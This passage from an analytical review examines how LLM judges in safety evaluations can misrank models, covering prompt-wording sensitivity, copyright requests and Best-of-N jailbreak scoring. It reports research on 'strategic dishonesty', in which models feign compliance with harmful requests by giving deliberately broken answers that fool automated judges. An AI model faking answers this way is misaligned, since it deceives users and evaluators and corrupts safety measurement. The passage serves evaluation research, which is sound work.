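|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, specialist, version 1 | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claim by claim, neutral, version 2 | 17.8% | 11.9% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Overall, specialist, version 1 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall, specialist, version 3 | 37.4% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

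The models' order by harm rate changes with the wording. GLM-5 has a higher harm rate than Sonnet 4.6 under nine of the 12 wordings, a lower rate under two and the same rate under one. Kimi K2.5 looks more harmful than Sonnet 4.6 under one wording and less harmful under the other 11.

These swaps are small. Sonnet 4.6's largest lead over GLM-5 is 1.8 points, or about seven responses, and Kimi's only lead over Sonnet 4.6 is about two responses. Unreadable judgments, 4.6% of the total or around 18 for each model and wording, were discarded, so the wordings did not cover exactly the same responses. The study reports that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 changed in 83.6% of bootstrap resamples. A resample counts if any two of the 12 wordings disagree on the order, which would happen often for two nearly tied models even if the judge's underlying error rates were equal.

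Relative distances between the models give a stronger test. Under equal error, every gap changes by the same factor when the wording changes, so

(p_Kimi − p_GPT) / (p_DeepSeek − p_GPT)

should be the same under every wording, because f_w and J_w cancel. In the table it is 0%, 37%, 29% and 39%. Kimi and GPT-4.1 tie under the first wording, which under equal error would mean that they tie under all of them, but under the last wording Kimi is 12.5 points higher. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 grows by a factor of 2.8 between those two wordings. For Kimi's lead to have grown by the same factor, it would have to have been 4.4 points under the first wording instead of zero. That is about three standard errors for independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

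Copyright requests may explain much of the failure. They make up 100 of the 400 requests, and their observed harm rate varied by 39.6 points between wordings of the judge prompt. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. All the prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which fits weapon instructions better than reproduced song lyrics. The judge may therefore have applied different thresholds under different wordings. If so, the measured harm rate would vary a lot between wordings for a model that often reproduces protected text, but very little for a model that refuses. This would be the task-mix kind of model-dependent error that Li describes, or a change in what the judge measures. The study does not report each model's results by category, so readers cannot repeat the check without the copyright requests.

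A ranking could pass the check by staying the same under every wording and still be wrong, for example if the judge always overlooked harm that followed model A's opening warnings. The study also has no human labels, and Sonnet 4.6 judged its own responses, so any leniency towards them could be present under all 12 wordings. The study reports two figures for how much GLM-5's harm rate varied. The main results give 18.6 points, which matches the individual rates, but an appendix gives 6.4.

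### False alarms confined to some models

Some models may produce a kind of harmless response that judges mistake for a harmful one, while other models rarely produce it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies one example. Instead of refusing a harmful request, a model can give an answer that looks helpful but contains deliberate errors that make it useless.

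The researchers first gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking an answer. Some models often chose to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Closely related models also differed. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were more likely to fake. In a second experiment, they instructed the models to fake. Fake answers fooled all eight judges tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

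A tendency like this could reverse a ranking when harm is rare. Suppose model A's true harm rate is 6% and model B's is 3%. The judge flags 90% of harmful responses from both models and 1% of ordinary harmless ones. But 5% of model B's harmless responses are fakes, and the judge flags 90% of those. The judge's false-positive rate on B is then 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 5.5%. The observed harm rates are 6.3% for A and 8.0% for B, so the safer model looks more harmful.

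The 5% frequency is hypothetical. Panfilov and colleagues told the models about the option or instructed them to use it, so their results do not show how often models would do this in an ordinary safety test, or what each model's false-positive rate would be. They cite reports of similar behaviour without such instructions, including joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in which responses that only seemed to comply caused errors in automated scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues describe another case, from a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently labelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such false alarms were rare for the other models.

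Human labels may not reveal fake answers. FAR.AI's labellers checked whether a response was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its labellers to judge intent and compliance, and to call a response harmful even if its instructions would fail. A convincing fake would therefore count as harmful in both audits. A judge that flags one is wrong only if the harm rate is supposed to measure the useful help a model gives rather than its willingness to help.

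A detector that reads a model's internal activations may help with the second definition. Panfilov and colleagues report that, for three open models instructed to fake, such detectors flagged over 99% of the fakes and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. But outside evaluators usually cannot access closed models' activations. Removing fakes only from the open models' results would lower those models' observed harm rates and leave the closed models' false alarms in place, which would itself make the error model-dependent.

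### Rankings checked against human labels

None of these studies shows a judge ranking two models by safety in the opposite order from human labels. This is weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because finding one requires labels for both flagged and unflagged responses from both models. Among these studies, only FAR.AI's audit of Gemini and Grok has those labels.

The closest case to a reversal between models is a reversal between attacks on a single model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge was Best-of-N, which tries many small variations of a request. The paper then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful, and Best-of-N fell from first place to last.

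That correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. For a single response to each request, precision × p equals Se × π, so the corrected order can still be wrong if sensitivity differs between attacks. Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 responses to a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge flagged several, the chance that at least one was truly harmful would be higher than the precision for a single response. The correction may therefore have lowered Best-of-N's score too far, so its place at the bottom is less certain than the finding that false alarms inflated its score.
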